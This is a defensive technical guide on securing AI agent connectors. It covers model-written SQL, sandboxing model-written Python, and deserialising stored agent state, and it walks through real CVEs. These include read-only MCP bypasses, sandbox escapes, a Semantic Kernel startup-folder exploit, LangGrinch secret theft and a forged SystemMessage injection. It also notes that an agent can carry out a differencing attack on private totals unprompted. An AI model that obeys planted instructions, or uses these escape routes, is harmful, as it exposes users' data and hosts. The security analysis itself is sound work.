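SQLite is a database engine that runs inside an application and normally keeps each database in a file. LlamaIndex's `JSONalyzeQueryEngine` loads a list of records into a temporary in-memory SQLite database, and a model writes SQL to analyse them. The data is a disposable copy, but SQLite can also open other database files, and it creates a file if none exists. An injected query could create files on the host or make the service unavailable (CVE-2024-12911). LlamaIndex now keeps the component in its experimental package, with a warning that it can create arbitrary files.

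A quick way to repair such a flaw is to reject any query that contains a dangerous keyword, such as `ATTACH`, SQLite's command for opening another file. But suppose the records are support tickets, and someone asks how many have a certain title:

`SELECT count(*) FROM tickets WHERE title = 'Cannot attach invoice'`

The ban rejects this harmless query because it treats a word in a title as a command. Like other blocklists, it may also miss a different SQLite command that has the same effect.

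SQLite offers a better control, called an authoriser. This is a function that the developer writes and SQLite calls while it compiles a query, once for each action the query would perform. For the tickets, it could be:

```
COLUMNS   = {("tickets", "title"), ("tickets", "status"), ("tickets", "")}
FUNCTIONS = {"count", "min", "max"}

function authorise(action, first, second):
    if action == SELECT: return ALLOW
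    if action == READ and (first, second) is in COLUMNS: return ALLOW
    if action == FUNCTION and second is in FUNCTIONS: return ALLOW
    return DENY
```

The entry with an empty column name permits queries that count a table's rows without reading any particular column. The query about invoices passes because "attach" is only part of a value, so SQLite reports no attach action. A query that does try to open a file reaches the last line, however the model phrases it, and SQLite refuses to compile the query.

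The connector has to install the authoriser after loading the records, since loading them involves writing to the database, and before running the model's query. The authoriser can't hide individual rows or limit how long a permitted query runs. An application can interrupt a long query with a separate SQLite mechanism, the progress handler.

### Read-only modes that allowed writing

Many agents now reach databases through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a connector that runs as a separate program. MCP is a common standard for offering tools to models. Several of these servers have a "read-only" mode in which the server, not the database, determines which queries count as reading.

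Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL ran each query inside a read-only transaction to prevent changes to the database. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that this failed because the server's database driver accepted several statements in one string, so a model-generated query could end the transaction and then change data. The fix sends the query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single command. Prepared statements usually carry parameters, but this one has none and is used only to block additional commands.

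A restricted database account would have prevented the unauthorised changes, but one user's query could still have disrupted another's. The server reused connections, so a setting changed by one query stayed in force for the next user. Datadog Security Labs showed that an attacker could set the time limit to one millisecond, after which almost every query on that connection failed. The repaired server therefore closes the connection after each call. Anthropic corrected its code in May 2025 and archived the project, but did not publish a corrected package. In August, people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week.

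Other servers inspected only part of the text. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes a package that checked whether a query began with `SELECT`, although its driver would also run any statements that followed. In *CVE-2026-48774*, Sawicki reports a similar flaw in ProxySQL. Its read-only tool checked the query against a weak blocklist, then ran it on a connection that allowed multiple statements. Akamai found that a server for the Apache Doris database validated only the first part of a query. The server also put an unchecked database name before the query, so the model could insert SQL through the argument meant for that name.

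AWS Labs' PostgreSQL server had a longer but still incomplete blocklist. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) warned that planted SQL could change data in read-only mode. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reported that an attacker could also run operating system commands on the database host, using a PostgreSQL export command that can pass data to another program. That attack required a self-managed database and an account with administrator rights or specific permission to start programs. Version 1.1.7 fixed both flaws. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* dates that version to 25 June, about ten weeks before the first bulletin, so teams that updated promptly were already protected.

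AWS's MySQL server had a related problem with comments inside a query. *CVE-2026-85788* (AWS, 2026) describes the server's read-only mode as "a best-effort safeguard" and the database user's permissions as the effective boundary. This is the right way to treat all read-only modes. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL* reports secondhand that the security tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around the read-only modes of 14 servers in July 2026.

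### Protections, beginning with the database

The connector should use a database account that can read the tables it needs but has no write permissions. The database then rejects any statement that deletes orders, however the model words it. PostgreSQL can also make the account's transactions read-only by default, but a session can turn that setting off, so it is not a substitute for withholding write permissions.

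A read-only account can still read every customer's rows. It may also be able to call a stored function that runs with its owner's permissions and changes data, so the developer has to review which functions the account can use. In a graph database, a read query may be able to load a URL, which can carry stolen data. A database role may also be able to read the server's files. After a flaw in the restricted mode of Postgres MCP Pro, Forkast advised operators to use a role without that permission.

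**Permitted views.** A view is a stored query that behaves like a table. The developer can create a view that includes an order's date, city and total but omits the customer's address and the company's internal fraud score, then give the account access only to that view. Microsoft (2026) describes a SQL server for agents that follows this approach by exposing only the tables, views and stored procedures listed in its configuration and limiting which fields each role may use.

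A view that only hides columns still returns every user's rows. By default, a PostgreSQL view reads its tables with its owner's permissions, which can bypass row-level security policies. Since version 15, the `security_invoker` option makes the view use the caller's permissions instead.

**Row-level security.** The kind of rule that keeps tenants apart can also limit each customer to their own orders. In PostgreSQL, the developer enables row-level security on the table and defines a policy:

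```
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT
    USING (customer_id = connected_customer());
```

Here the developer writes the function `connected_customer()`, which returns the customer number for the current connection. Its security depends on where it gets that number. Many applications store the user's identity in a session setting, which is safe as long as the application writes all the SQL. A model-written query could change the setting, because PostgreSQL's `set_config()` function can do this from inside an ordinary `SELECT`. HOL reports that AWS Labs' blocklist had missed this function.

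The safest arrangement is a separate database login for each user. If there are too many users for that, an account other than the model's can record which customer each connection serves, in a table the model's account can't change. The connector must clear that record before it reuses the connection. SQL Server also lets an application lock a session value so that later queries can't alter it.

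Administrators bypass row-level security, and in PostgreSQL a table's owner does too by default. AWS therefore advises against connecting as an administrator. Row-level security also leaves every column of a permitted row visible, so it needs to be combined with a view or column-level permissions.

Before running the query, the connector can parse it, require exactly one `SELECT` statement, and check every table and function against an allowlist. This catches many mistakes early and lets the connector return a clear error that the model can use to retry. The parser must interpret the text exactly as the database does, which is hard to ensure, so the database's own parser is the best choice. Parsing also doesn't establish whether the user is entitled to the rows, so it should be a second check in addition to database permissions.

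In tests by Wang and colleagues, one agent accepted a query that paired every row of one table with every row of another. Each table had 13.8 million rows, so there were about 190 trillion pairs. The agent stopped responding for 30 minutes because it had no way to cancel the query. The connector should time each query itself and cancel slow ones from a separate connection, because a query may be able to change the time limit stored in its own session.

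A row limit restricts how much a query returns but not how much work the database does, since a sum over a whole table returns a single row. A query can also join thousands of values into one long string, so the connector needs a limit on the size of the result. Neither limit stops an attacker from making many small queries, so the connector also needs a quota per user.

### Fourteen orders out of 10,000

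Suppose the travel company has 10,000 orders worth €1,500,000 in total. Customer 5 owns 14 of them, worth €2,100, and asks, "How much have I spent with you?" The correct query is:

`SELECT sum(total) FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5`

The model may omit the ownership condition and write `SELECT sum(total) FROM orders`, either by mistake or because of a prompt injection. The database handles the query the same way in either case.

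| Connection | Orders in the sum | Answer | Other customers' orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account | 10,000 | €1,500,000 | 9,986 |
| Row-level security | 14 | €2,100 | 0 |

With the shared account, the customer learns the company's total sales. If the model's query had returned individual orders instead, a limit of 100 rows would have reduced the leak but not prevented it. A random 100 orders would include, on average, 100 × 14 / 10,000 = 0.14 of the customer's own, so nearly every row would belong to someone else.

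With row-level security, the faulty query gives the right answer because the database adds the missing condition. The same rule can make other answers wrong. If the customer asks how many orders the company has received from all customers, the database counts only that customer's 14 orders, and the model may present 14 as the company's total. The tool's description should therefore state that it can access only the current customer's orders.

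### What a permitted query can still reveal

The company may want its agent to answer some questions about all orders, such as which cities are popular. Suppose it adds a view that gives totals for any selection of cities, and refuses selections with fewer than ten orders so that nobody can single out a customer. Only one order is for L'Aquila, so a request for that city alone fails. But the customer can ask for two larger totals:

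- All cities: €1,500,000
- All cities except L'Aquila: €1,499,680

Both queries cover thousands of orders and pass the minimum-size rule, but the difference between their results, €320, is the price of one person's order. Statisticians call this a differencing attack, and an agent given a broad enough task can carry one out without being asked to. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an attacker who combined permitted queries this way succeeded in 16% to 44% of attempts, depending on the model. The attack succeeded in 12% of attempts on BigQuery's agent and in none on Databricks'.

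The company can prevent this by offering totals only for fixed groups, with small cities merged into one large enough group. Checking each query separately can't reveal the problem, so if users need to choose their own groups, the system has to track what each user has already learned or add a little random noise to every total.

Row-level security also doesn't protect the customer's own 14 orders from an attacker who plants an instruction, because the resulting query runs as the customer and the database correctly allows it. If the agent can also send email, it can send those orders outside the company without any query breaking a rule.

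## Running programs written by the model

SQL can group and total records, but it is poorly suited to drawing charts, fitting trends or passing one tool's result to another. For such work, many agent frameworks let the model write a program, usually in Python, which the framework then runs.

### Why agents run code

The earliest reason to run programs written by a model was arithmetic. A language model predicts digits the way it predicts words, and early models often got long sums wrong. If a guest asks the price of five nights at €120 with 10% off from the third night, the model can write `2 * 120 + 3 * 120 * 0.9` and Python calculates the total, €564. The same approach works for data analysis. A table of 10,000 orders may not fit into the model's input, but the model can write a program to analyze it after seeing the column names and a few rows.

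A program can also replace a series of tool calls. Normally each result goes back to the model, which then makes the next call. Pydantic, which makes Monty, a Python interpreter for agents, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the weather in London and Paris both ways. With separate tool calls, the agent needed four requests to the model, 12.2 seconds and $0.019. When the model wrote one short program that called the same tools, it needed two requests, 9.1 seconds and $0.017. Pydantic calls this saving modest and expects larger savings on longer tasks. Cloudflare, Anthropic and Hugging Face have built similar systems, as Pydantic notes, so connector developers will often encounter this design.

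### From the math chain to dataframe engines

LangChain's `LLMMathChain` asked the model to turn a question into Python and ran the reply with `exec()`, which can run whole programs rather than just the single expression `eval()` accepts. In versions up to 0.0.131, an attacker could therefore use prompt injection to run any code, according to MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023). The fix came in version 0.0.142, according to Safety, a database of vulnerable Python packages. It changed the chain to pass the model's expression to numexpr, a library for fast numerical calculation.

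The replacement had the same flaw. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that numexpr's `evaluate` function itself called Python's `eval()` without properly sanitizing the text. GitHub's *GHSA-f73w-4m7g-ch9x* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the patched version and notes only that numexpr is an optional dependency. That helps applications that don't install numexpr, but those that use the math chain still need it, so their safety depends on which version they install.

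A calculator needs only numbers, brackets and a few operators, which a small evaluator like the travel company's can handle. The evaluator should limit the size of powers, because 9^(9^9) has about 370 million digits.

LangChain's program-aided chain, `PALChain`, had the model write a multi-step program to solve a word problem, then ran the program with `exec()` (CVE-2023-36258). LangChain moved the chain to an experimental package and made it reject programs that contained imports or certain commands. The check missed another way to load a module, which led to a second vulnerability, CVE-2023-44467.

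Dataframe query engines let a model write pandas code to query tables. LlamaIndex's `PandasQueryEngine` shows the model the first rows of a table, asks for a Python expression that answers the user's question, and runs it. The engine allowed the expression to use nine named libraries. HiddenLayer's *LlamaIndex Vulnerability Report* (2024) notes that six of the nine were large third-party packages, including pandas, which can read and write files and load stored objects in a format that can run code. An attacker who planted an instruction in the table could get the model to write an expression that uses these functions.

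An allowlist entry for a whole library, such as pandas, permits every function in it, including those never meant for untrusted users. Semantic Kernel's repaired filter avoids this by listing individual functions, but a useful list for data analysis would need hundreds of entries.

LlamaIndex's maintainers replied that their policy exempts the experimental package from CVEs because its risks are already known and the documentation warns of them. They gave a similar answer about Evaporate, a component that runs model-written functions without checking them and whose source code contains the comment "There are definitely security holes with this approach". LangChain's dataframe agent still executes code after its official fix. Of these uses, only arithmetic was narrow enough for the developers to replace Python with something smaller.

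### Restricting Python from inside

Semantic Kernel's check on filters failed even though a filter needs very little of Python. Programs written by the model need loops, functions, error handling and libraries, which give an attacker far more features to exploit.

Attackers were escaping Python sandboxes years before agents began to run model-written code. In 2010, Victor Stinner released pysandbox, which ran untrusted code in the same interpreter as the application and hid dangerous functions from it. Attackers found the first way out within three months, and others followed. In 2013, a hacking challenge produced two more in less than a day. One used the function that compiles Python code, whose syntax error messages include the faulty line and so could reveal lines from any file on the disk.

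Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, gave two reasons for abandoning pysandbox after three years. First, a single bug anywhere in the Python interpreter was enough to escape the sandbox, and two of the interpreter's directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C code. Second, the protections made the sandbox useless for real programs; for example, code inside it could not delete an entry from a dictionary. Stinner concluded that the whole Python process has to run inside an external sandbox. Coghlan (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, went further and trusted only operating-system mechanisms, adding that even Lua, a much smaller language, is hard to secure inside a process.

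Another attempt, in 2016, analysed the syntax tree and replaced Python's function for looking up attributes. *Challenge* (Stinner, 2016) reports several ways to bypass it.

Hugging Face's smolagents has a local executor that runs the model's program by evaluating each node of its syntax tree. This gives it more control than a check before `exec()`, but the program still handles real Python objects, which link to the rest of the process. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) describes an escape that led to remote code execution despite checks both before and during the run. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0. In September 2025, JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025) reported another escape in versions before 1.21.0, through internal attributes that the executor had not fully checked. Six months later, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) recorded that this second fix was incomplete and that a working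 attack was public.

The severity rating of that last flaw depends on the version of the scoring system. INCIBE gives it 7.5 (high) under version 2, 6.3 (medium) under version 3 and 2.1 (low) under version 4. A team that sorts its alerts by version 4 scores would put a public sandbox escape near the bottom of the list.

PraisonAI, another agent framework, advertised three layers of defence for its code tool. GitLab's *GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9* (2026) reports that only two were active by default and that an attacker could get past both. The syntax-tree check looked for forbidden names in the program's text, but a program can put a name together while it runs. Some of Python's built-in operations also look up attributes in C code, where no check on the program's text applies. Forbidding more names does not solve either problem.

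### Interpreters built for the purpose

Monty is a new interpreter for a subset of Python. Pydantic wrote it in Rust and left out any way to reach files, the network or the host's settings, so a program inside it can affect the outside world only through functions that the developer supplies. In pysandbox, programs could reach the host through ordinary language features because the host's objects were in the same interpreter. Monty has its own objects, so an attacker needs a bug in the interpreter or in a supplied function.

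Pydantic has tested this by offering money to anyone who could read a secret from the host. In the first round, a researcher from Veria Labs succeeded in less than 48 hours. Pydantic traces the escape to two errors that had to occur together. First, Monty's garbage collector, which frees the memory of unused objects, could free a list while the interpreter was still sorting it, and the attacker could put another object in its place. Second, Monty's developers had switched off some of the Rust compiler's checks in a small part of the code for speed and simplicity. The compiler normally prevents one object from being mistaken for another in this way. Without the second error, Monty would probably just have crashed. Version 0.0.16 fixes the problem.

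One escape in more than a million attacks is weaker evidence of security than the company suggests, because the 1.5 million requests came from about 650 addresses, or roughly 2,300 each, and many must have been automated variations on a few ideas. The time a skilled researcher needed to escape is better evidence. In the second round, which began at the end of May 2026, nobody escaped or read a secret. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* announced a third round for August, with a bounty of up to $20,000.

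Between rounds, Pydantic moved Monty into its own process. Monty had previously run inside the application, where an escape from the sandbox compromises the host, as Prefect, a sponsor of the second round, said in Pydantic's announcement. The separate process also contains parser crashes and lets the application kill a program that ignores its time limit. Pydantic's language-level sandbox now follows Stinner's advice, though the interpreter inside the process is much smaller than the one he was discussing.

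The evidence so far supports using Monty as one layer of protection for short programs that call tools. Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21* still labels the interpreter experimental, although companies already use it in production. Monty can't import third-party packages, so a program that needs pandas has to get the equivalent through supplied functions. Each supplied function widens what the program can reach. Pydantic's example for collecting prices from websites supplies an `open_page` function that takes a web address, which the code shown does not restrict. The `fetch_page` function in the travel company's agent had the same weakness.

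### Levels of isolation

Code that needs full Python has to be isolated by a mechanism outside the language. These mechanisms differ mainly in how much they share with the host, especially its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. Programs request these resources through system calls, and any system call available to untrusted code could let it exploit a kernel bug.

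A separate process has its own memory, and the host can kill it, but by default it runs under the same account as its parent and can open the same files and network connections. PraisonAI's tool already used a separate process, but little else restricted the program once the language restrictions failed. A separate process contains a program reliably only when the operating system restricts it, for example with seccomp, a Linux feature that limits its system calls. PyPy, an alternative Python interpreter, has a sandboxed version that performs no input or output itself and instead sends every request through a pipe to an outer process, which decides what to allow.

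A container gives the process its own view of the file system and network but still uses the host's kernel. Its weak points are kernel bugs, the software that starts containers, and whatever the developer connects to them. In CVE-2024-21626, the widely used container program runc left open a reference to the host's file system, which let a malicious container escape. A developer can also allow an escape by giving a container access to Docker's control socket, because the process inside can then start a new container that includes the host's files.

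A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, runs between the model's code and the host. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. Each system call takes longer, and some software doesn't work under it.

A small virtual machine gives the code its own kernel, so the code shares only the hardware and the virtual machine manager. An attacker usually has to break both the inner kernel and the manager to escape. AWS designed Firecracker for this kind of isolation and aimed to start the guest system within 125 milliseconds.

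WebAssembly is an instruction format that confines a program to its own block of memory and the functions its host provides. Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. It normally lets Python code call JavaScript, so how well it confines that code depends on the surrounding program. On a server where JavaScript can open files, the Python code may be able to open them too.

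Pydantic, which was promoting Monty, measured 0.004 milliseconds to run a tiny program in Monty, 195 in Docker, about 1,000 or more in hosted sandboxes and 2,800 in Pyodide. The Monty figure dates from when it ran inside the application, so it excludes the time needed to start a separate process.

| Isolation | Shared with the host | Start-up | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | The kernel and, by default, the account's files and network | Typically tens of milliseconds for Python | Missing restrictions; kernel bugs |
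| Container | The kernel | About 195 ms | Kernel bugs; flaws in container software; shared folders and sockets |
| User-space kernel | A limited set of kernel calls | Similar to a container | Bugs in the substitute kernel; slower system calls |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the virtual machine manager | From about 125 ms; about a second or more as a hosted service | Bugs in the manager or the processor |
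| WebAssembly | The process that runs it, outside the program's own memory | About 2,800 ms for Pyodide, far less for small programs | Bugs in the runtime; functions the host hands in |

Start-up time is a fairly weak reason to choose light isolation. The weather comparison took 9.1 seconds, nearly all of it probably spent waiting for the model and the weather service. Starting a Docker container would have added about 2% to that time, and a hosted sandbox that takes one second to start would have added about 11%. These delays would add up for an agent that runs dozens of tiny programs in a conversation, but it can keep one sandbox open for the whole conversation.

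A small virtual machine is the best default for running full Python that a model wrote under the influence of untrusted text, and a user-space kernel is the next choice. A plain container is acceptable when an escape would reach nothing valuable, for example on a machine that runs only sandboxes and holds no passwords. Combining layers also helps, because an attacker needs three escapes instead of one when Monty runs in a restricted process on a separate machine.

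### The file-transfer function in Semantic Kernel

Semantic Kernel's `SessionsPythonPlugin` let an attacker run code on the host despite its strong isolation (CVE-2026-25592). The plug-in sends the model's Python to a session in Microsoft's cloud. Each session is isolated by a Hyper-V boundary, the kind that separates virtual machines, according to Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*. The code can use only the session's own files.

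The plug-in had functions for uploading files, such as tables, and downloading files, such as charts. These functions ran on the host, in the same process as the agent. The download function took the name of a file in the session and a path on the host, then wrote the file to that path. It was meant for the developer's code, but the maintainers had accidentally marked it as a tool in the .NET version, so the model received a description of its arguments. Nothing limited the path, so the model could write files anywhere the host process could.

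Microsoft's researchers showed how two permitted tool calls could together lead to a full compromise. An injected instruction had the model create a script in the session, where it was harmless, and then download it to a folder whose contents Windows runs when a user signs in. The script ran on the host at the next sign-in. No code had to break out of the virtual machine, because the host fetched the file itself.

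The first part of the repair removed the marker that exposed the download function to the model. The model can no longer call the function, which is enough to stop the attack. The second part protects developers who call the function from their own code, perhaps with a file name generated by the model. The function now works out the full path and requires it to be inside one of a list of permitted directories.

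Uploads had the reverse problem in both the Python and .NET versions. The upload function accepted any path on the host, so an injected instruction could bypass the sandbox's isolation by copying a private key or password file into the session. The model's code could then read the file and leak its contents through the program's output, or over the network if the session had access.

Microsoft describes the new upload protections as "opt-in", which could mean they are off until a developer turns them on. Miggo describes a safer default, in which uploads themselves are off until the developer sets `EnableDangerousFileUploads` and lists the permitted directories. A team can check its own version by trying to upload a harmless file with the default settings.

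The published records differ on which packages are affected. The text of GitHub's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026) mentions only the .NET edition, but its machine-readable data also lists the Python package before version 1.39.3, which fits the upload flaw. The text places the .NET fix in version 1.71.0 of `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Plugins.Core`, while NIST's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026) names `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core`. A scanner that checks only the package NIST names could miss an old copy of the other, so .NET teams should check both. Python teams need at least 1.39.4 anyway because of the search-filter flaw. For those who can't upgrade, GitHub suggests a filter that inspects every call to the two functions and allows only listed paths.

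The case supports a general rule that an attacker can do whatever code can do inside the sandbox, plus whatever the host functions callable from the sandbox will do with arguments the attacker can influence. A stronger virtual machine restricts only what the code can do inside the sandbox. In this plug-in, the host functions could write any file the host process could write, so a stronger virtual machine would not have protected those files.

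Other agents have similar gaps. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents and found 15 security issues, including file tools that could work outside the user's project folder. By combining such issues, they ran commands of their choice in five agents and extracted data from anywhere on the machine in four, all without the user's approval.

### Checking a path

Suppose the travel company lets customers ask for charts of their spending. The host fetches the customer's 14 orders through the row-level security rule and places them in a sandbox. The model's program draws a chart there, and a host function copies it to `/srv/agent/exports`.

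The safest version of that function generates the file name itself, as the company's `save_itinerary` tool now does. If customers must be able to choose names, the function has to check where each name leads. The same location can have many names: in a path, `..` means the directory above, and a symbolic link is an entry that points somewhere else. The University of Wisconsin's course on secure programming defines the canonical path as the unique name that remains once all such special elements are gone. The check has to use this form:

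```
ROOT = resolve("/srv/agent/exports")

function destination(name):
    path = resolve(join(ROOT, name))     # removes ".." and follows links
    if ROOT is not one of the parent directories of path: reject
    if path already exists: reject
    return path
```

Suppose there is a neighbouring directory called `exports-old`, and that `exports` contains a link named `archive` that leads to `/srv/agent/archive`. Four harmless names then give these results:

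| Name supplied | Resolved path | Begins with the text `/srv/agent/exports` | Inside the directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| `spending.png` | `/srv/agent/exports/spending.png` | yes | yes |
| `drafts/../spending.png` | `/srv/agent/exports/spending.png` | yes | yes |
| `../exports-old/spending.png` | `/srv/agent/exports-old/spending.png` | yes | no |
| `archive/spending.png` | `/srv/agent/archive/spending.png` | no | no |

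The function compares directories instead of text because a simple text comparison would accept the third name, since `exports-old` begins with the same letters as `exports`. The second name is unusual but legitimate, and a rule that banned `..` would reject it for no benefit.

The fourth name depends on how the program resolves paths. Miggo reports that Semantic Kernel uses `os.path.realpath` in Python and `Path.GetFullPath` in .NET. The Python function follows symbolic links, whereas the .NET function only normalizes the text of the path. A .NET developer should therefore make sure the permitted directories contain no links leading out of them, or resolve the links separately.

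Another program could also replace a directory with a link in the short gap between the check and the write. The simplest defence is to let only the host process write to `exports`. On Linux, the host process can also have the kernel reject, while opening the file, any path that leaves a given directory, which closes the gap.

Every file in an archive needs this check because each has its own path. OpenStack's *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal* cites a flaw in OpenStack software where unpacking an untrusted archive could overwrite files on the host.

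Choosing the permitted directory matters as much as checking it. A correct check does no good if the operating system or the application loads programs from that directory. For uploads, the directory should hold only copies of files meant for the current task. A user's home directory is a bad choice because it often contains keys and saved passwords.

### Network, credentials and lifetime

The chart program needs no network, so its sandbox should have none. If a program does need outside data, a host function or a proxy (a program that relays web requests) can fetch it from destinations on an allowlist. The function or proxy should check the destination's IP address as well as its name, since a harmless-looking name can point to a machine on the internal network, and it should repeat the check after every redirect. Many cloud machines can obtain credentials from an internal address, which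 the sandbox must never be able to reach. Even an allowed destination can receive stolen data if it accepts uploads from anyone, as a file-sharing site does.

Passwords and access keys should stay on the host. In Pydantic's first contest, the secret was in an environment variable, which a process can read directly, so the escape revealed it at once. A host function can use a password for the program without revealing it, but the function must check what the signed-in user is allowed to do. If the program must hold a credential itself, the credential should expire within minutes and work only for that user's data.

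A program can also call a host function far more often than a model would. A loop can send 1,000 emails before the model receives the result of the first, and a monitor that checks the conversation between tool calls gets no new text until the program ends. Each function therefore needs its own checks and a limit on calls per run.

The host should limit a program's time, memory and output, and should do so from outside the interpreter. Stinner had to remove pysandbox's time limit because it couldn't interrupt long calculations in C code, whereas an operating system can kill any process. *Running Untrusted Python Code* shows how to limit memory, processor time and file size for a Python process on Linux. A program that is only waiting uses almost no processor time, so the host also has to limit elapsed time.

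A sandbox that stays open can carry one user's data or altered code into the next user's work. Each conversation should have its own sandbox, and the host should destroy it and its files when the conversation ends. Even a sandbox used for one conversation may be too long-lived if the conversation reads a stranger's document and later handles private records, because code planted through the document could still be there. Starting a fresh sandbox before handling the records takes about a second.

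## Model output that is stored and later loaded as objects

Agents save their state so that a user can return the next day or a task can continue after the server restarts, and this saved state remains after a sandbox is destroyed. In LangChain's LangGraph library, a checkpointer writes the state to a database at each step. The state typically includes the messages so far, the model's tool calls and their results, and metadata such as the user's name and the step number. Much of this comes from the model or its input, and the framework later loads it back into the program.

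### Reading a record and rebuilding an object

Suppose the travel company's agent saves a guest's arrival date. In a running program the date is an object, with functions for counting nights or finding the weekday. A database stores only text and bytes, so the framework converts the object when it saves it (serialisation) and builds it again when it loads it (deserialisation). One common method is to save the name of the type next to the value:

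```
{"user": "alice", "step": 1,
 "arrival": {"make": "date", "from": "2026-12-24"},
 "note": "Late arrival"}
```

A program that only reads this record gets text, numbers and dictionaries (sets of named values), but one that rebuilds objects finds the class or function named in `make` and calls it with the value in `from`.

| Saved value | Result of reading | Result of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
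| `"Late arrival"` | Text | The same text |
| `{"make": "date", "from": "2026-12-24"}` | A dictionary with two strings | A date object |
| `{"make": "PLACEHOLDER", "from": "hello"}` | A dictionary with two strings | Whatever `PLACEHOLDER` does when the program calls it with "hello" |

If an attacker can get the last of these values saved as the guest's note, they choose what the program runs. Some formats allow this by design. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, can contain calls to any function, and Python's documentation warns against loading pickled data from an untrusted source.

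### Harm in a later session

The planted value does nothing until a program loads it, which may happen days after the attacker's conversation ended. As with second-order SQL injection, the code that saves the value and the code that loads it can each look correct when read alone.

The attack also doesn't require the agent to have a dangerous tool. In Claroty's August 2026 podcast interview, *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal describes asking an agent to make an ordinary tool call with certain arguments. A prompt-injection filter is unlikely to block such a request, because the tool may be harmless. The damage occurs when the framework rebuilds its own record of the call.

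If the rebuilt object runs code, that code runs in the server process, which normally serves every user. An attacker who can load only their own conversation may therefore reach everyone else's. According to the security company Check Point, a compromised LangGraph server exposes the keys for paid model services, all past conversations, any customer records the agent has handled, and a way into the internal network.

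### LangGrinch, a reserved key in ordinary data

LangChain's core package marks its saved objects with the key `lc`. When its loading functions, `load()` and `loads()`, find a dictionary with this key, they rebuild a LangChain object from it. The LangGrinch flaw (CVE-2025-68664) was in the functions that save data, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`. They did not escape ordinary dictionaries that contained `lc`, so the loading functions treated those dictionaries as saved LangChain objects. Microsoft describes this as a failure to keep data separate from control signals.

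A model can supply such a dictionary. LangChain's messages have free-form fields, such as `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`, for extra data that arrives with a model's reply. A prompt injection can influence these fields, and some of the framework's streaming functions save and reload them internally. LangChain's advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) reproduces, calls this the most common route of attack. It lists twelve affected uses, including message history, certain caches and prompts from LangChain's public hub. In several of them, the application's developer never calls a loading function.

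The security company Cyata (2025) found the flaw by starting at the loader and working backwards. The search took a long time because the loader worked as intended and the error was a missing step in the saving code. The error had been there for two and a half years. Reviewers can look for such omissions directly by listing every key that a loader treats as special and checking that the saving code escapes each one.

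The most certain harm was the exposure of secrets. LangChain's format has a type for secrets, and by default the loader replaced each object of that type with the value of the environment variable it named. If the application then showed the loaded data to the attacker, it revealed the secret.

Cyata also found a way to steal secrets without seeing any reply. The loader built only classes from approved packages, and most of those were harmless to create, but one class for Amazon's model service sent a web request as soon as the loader built it. The attacker could choose the address and have the loader put a secret into the request. The class is in `langchain_aws`, which is missing from the advisory's list of approved packages, so reviewers should rely on Cyata's longer list.

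It is less clear whether LangGrinch allowed remote code execution. One approved class holds a prompt template in Jinja2, a template language that can run Python code when a program fills in the template. Cyata could build the template through the loader, but the application still had to fill it in afterwards. Cyata suspected there was a way to run code without that step but had not confirmed one. Tal called the flaw remote code execution in the August interview but did not describe such a method. The advisory's score of 9.3 is based on a high loss of confidentiality and only a low effect on data integrity, which fits stolen secrets better than full control of a server.

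LangChain's JavaScript edition had the same error in its `toJSON()` method, according to Docker's *CVE-2025-68665*.

### The repair and a second round

LangChain's saving functions now wrap any ordinary dictionary that contains `lc`, so that the loader returns it as data. This protects only records saved after the upgrade. Such dictionaries in older records are still unwrapped, so LangChain's changes to the loader are just as important. By default, the loader now builds a narrower set of classes, no longer reads secrets from the environment, and refuses Jinja2 templates.

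The repair was incomplete. In May 2026, OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) reported that some older LangChain functions still set the loader to accept every class the framework can save (CVE-2026-44843). A faulty check for secrets could also leave some marked dictionaries without the new wrapping. LangChain corrected that check and is retiring the older functions.

The May advisory also describes an attack that uses only harmless classes. LangChain saves each message as an object of a particular type, and a `SystemMessage` normally carries the developer's instructions. An attacker who submits a dictionary marked as a `SystemMessage` can make the loader build one containing the attacker's text. If the application keeps this message in the chat history, the model receives it in later turns as though the developer had written it. An allowlist of types cannot prevent this if the application needs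 that type.

The application can prevent it by restricting what each field may contain before the data reaches LangChain. If the chat endpoint accepts only a string as the user's message, a dictionary never gets into the history. According to the advisory, applications that do this are unlikely to be exposed.

### The LangGraph chain

An application built with LangGraph can search its saved states by their metadata, for instance for all states from step 1. The function `get_state_history()` takes a filter of field names and values and passes it to the checkpointer. In the SQLite version, the checkpointer sent the values as parameters but pasted the field names into the query, as Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, explains. With the field `guest's rating`, the condition would be:

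`json_extract(CAST(metadata AS TEXT), '$.guest's rating') = ?`

As in Spring AI, a field name could therefore change the query (CVE-2025-67644).

In most applications, such an injection exposes or damages records. Here it also controlled what the framework loaded, because LangGraph rebuilds objects from the `checkpoint` column of every row the query returns. SQL lets a query add a row of made-up values to its results, so an injected field name could make LangGraph load a state that had never been saved.

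The loader's own flaw (CVE-2026-28277) completed the chain. LangGraph stores states in MessagePack, a compact binary format that resembles JSON but lets developers define extra types. One of LangGraph's extra types consisted of a module name, the name of an item in that module, and an argument. The loader imported the module and called the item with the argument, without checking either name. LangGraph had turned pickle off by default, but this type let stored MessagePack data trigger function calls when loaded, much as pickle data can.

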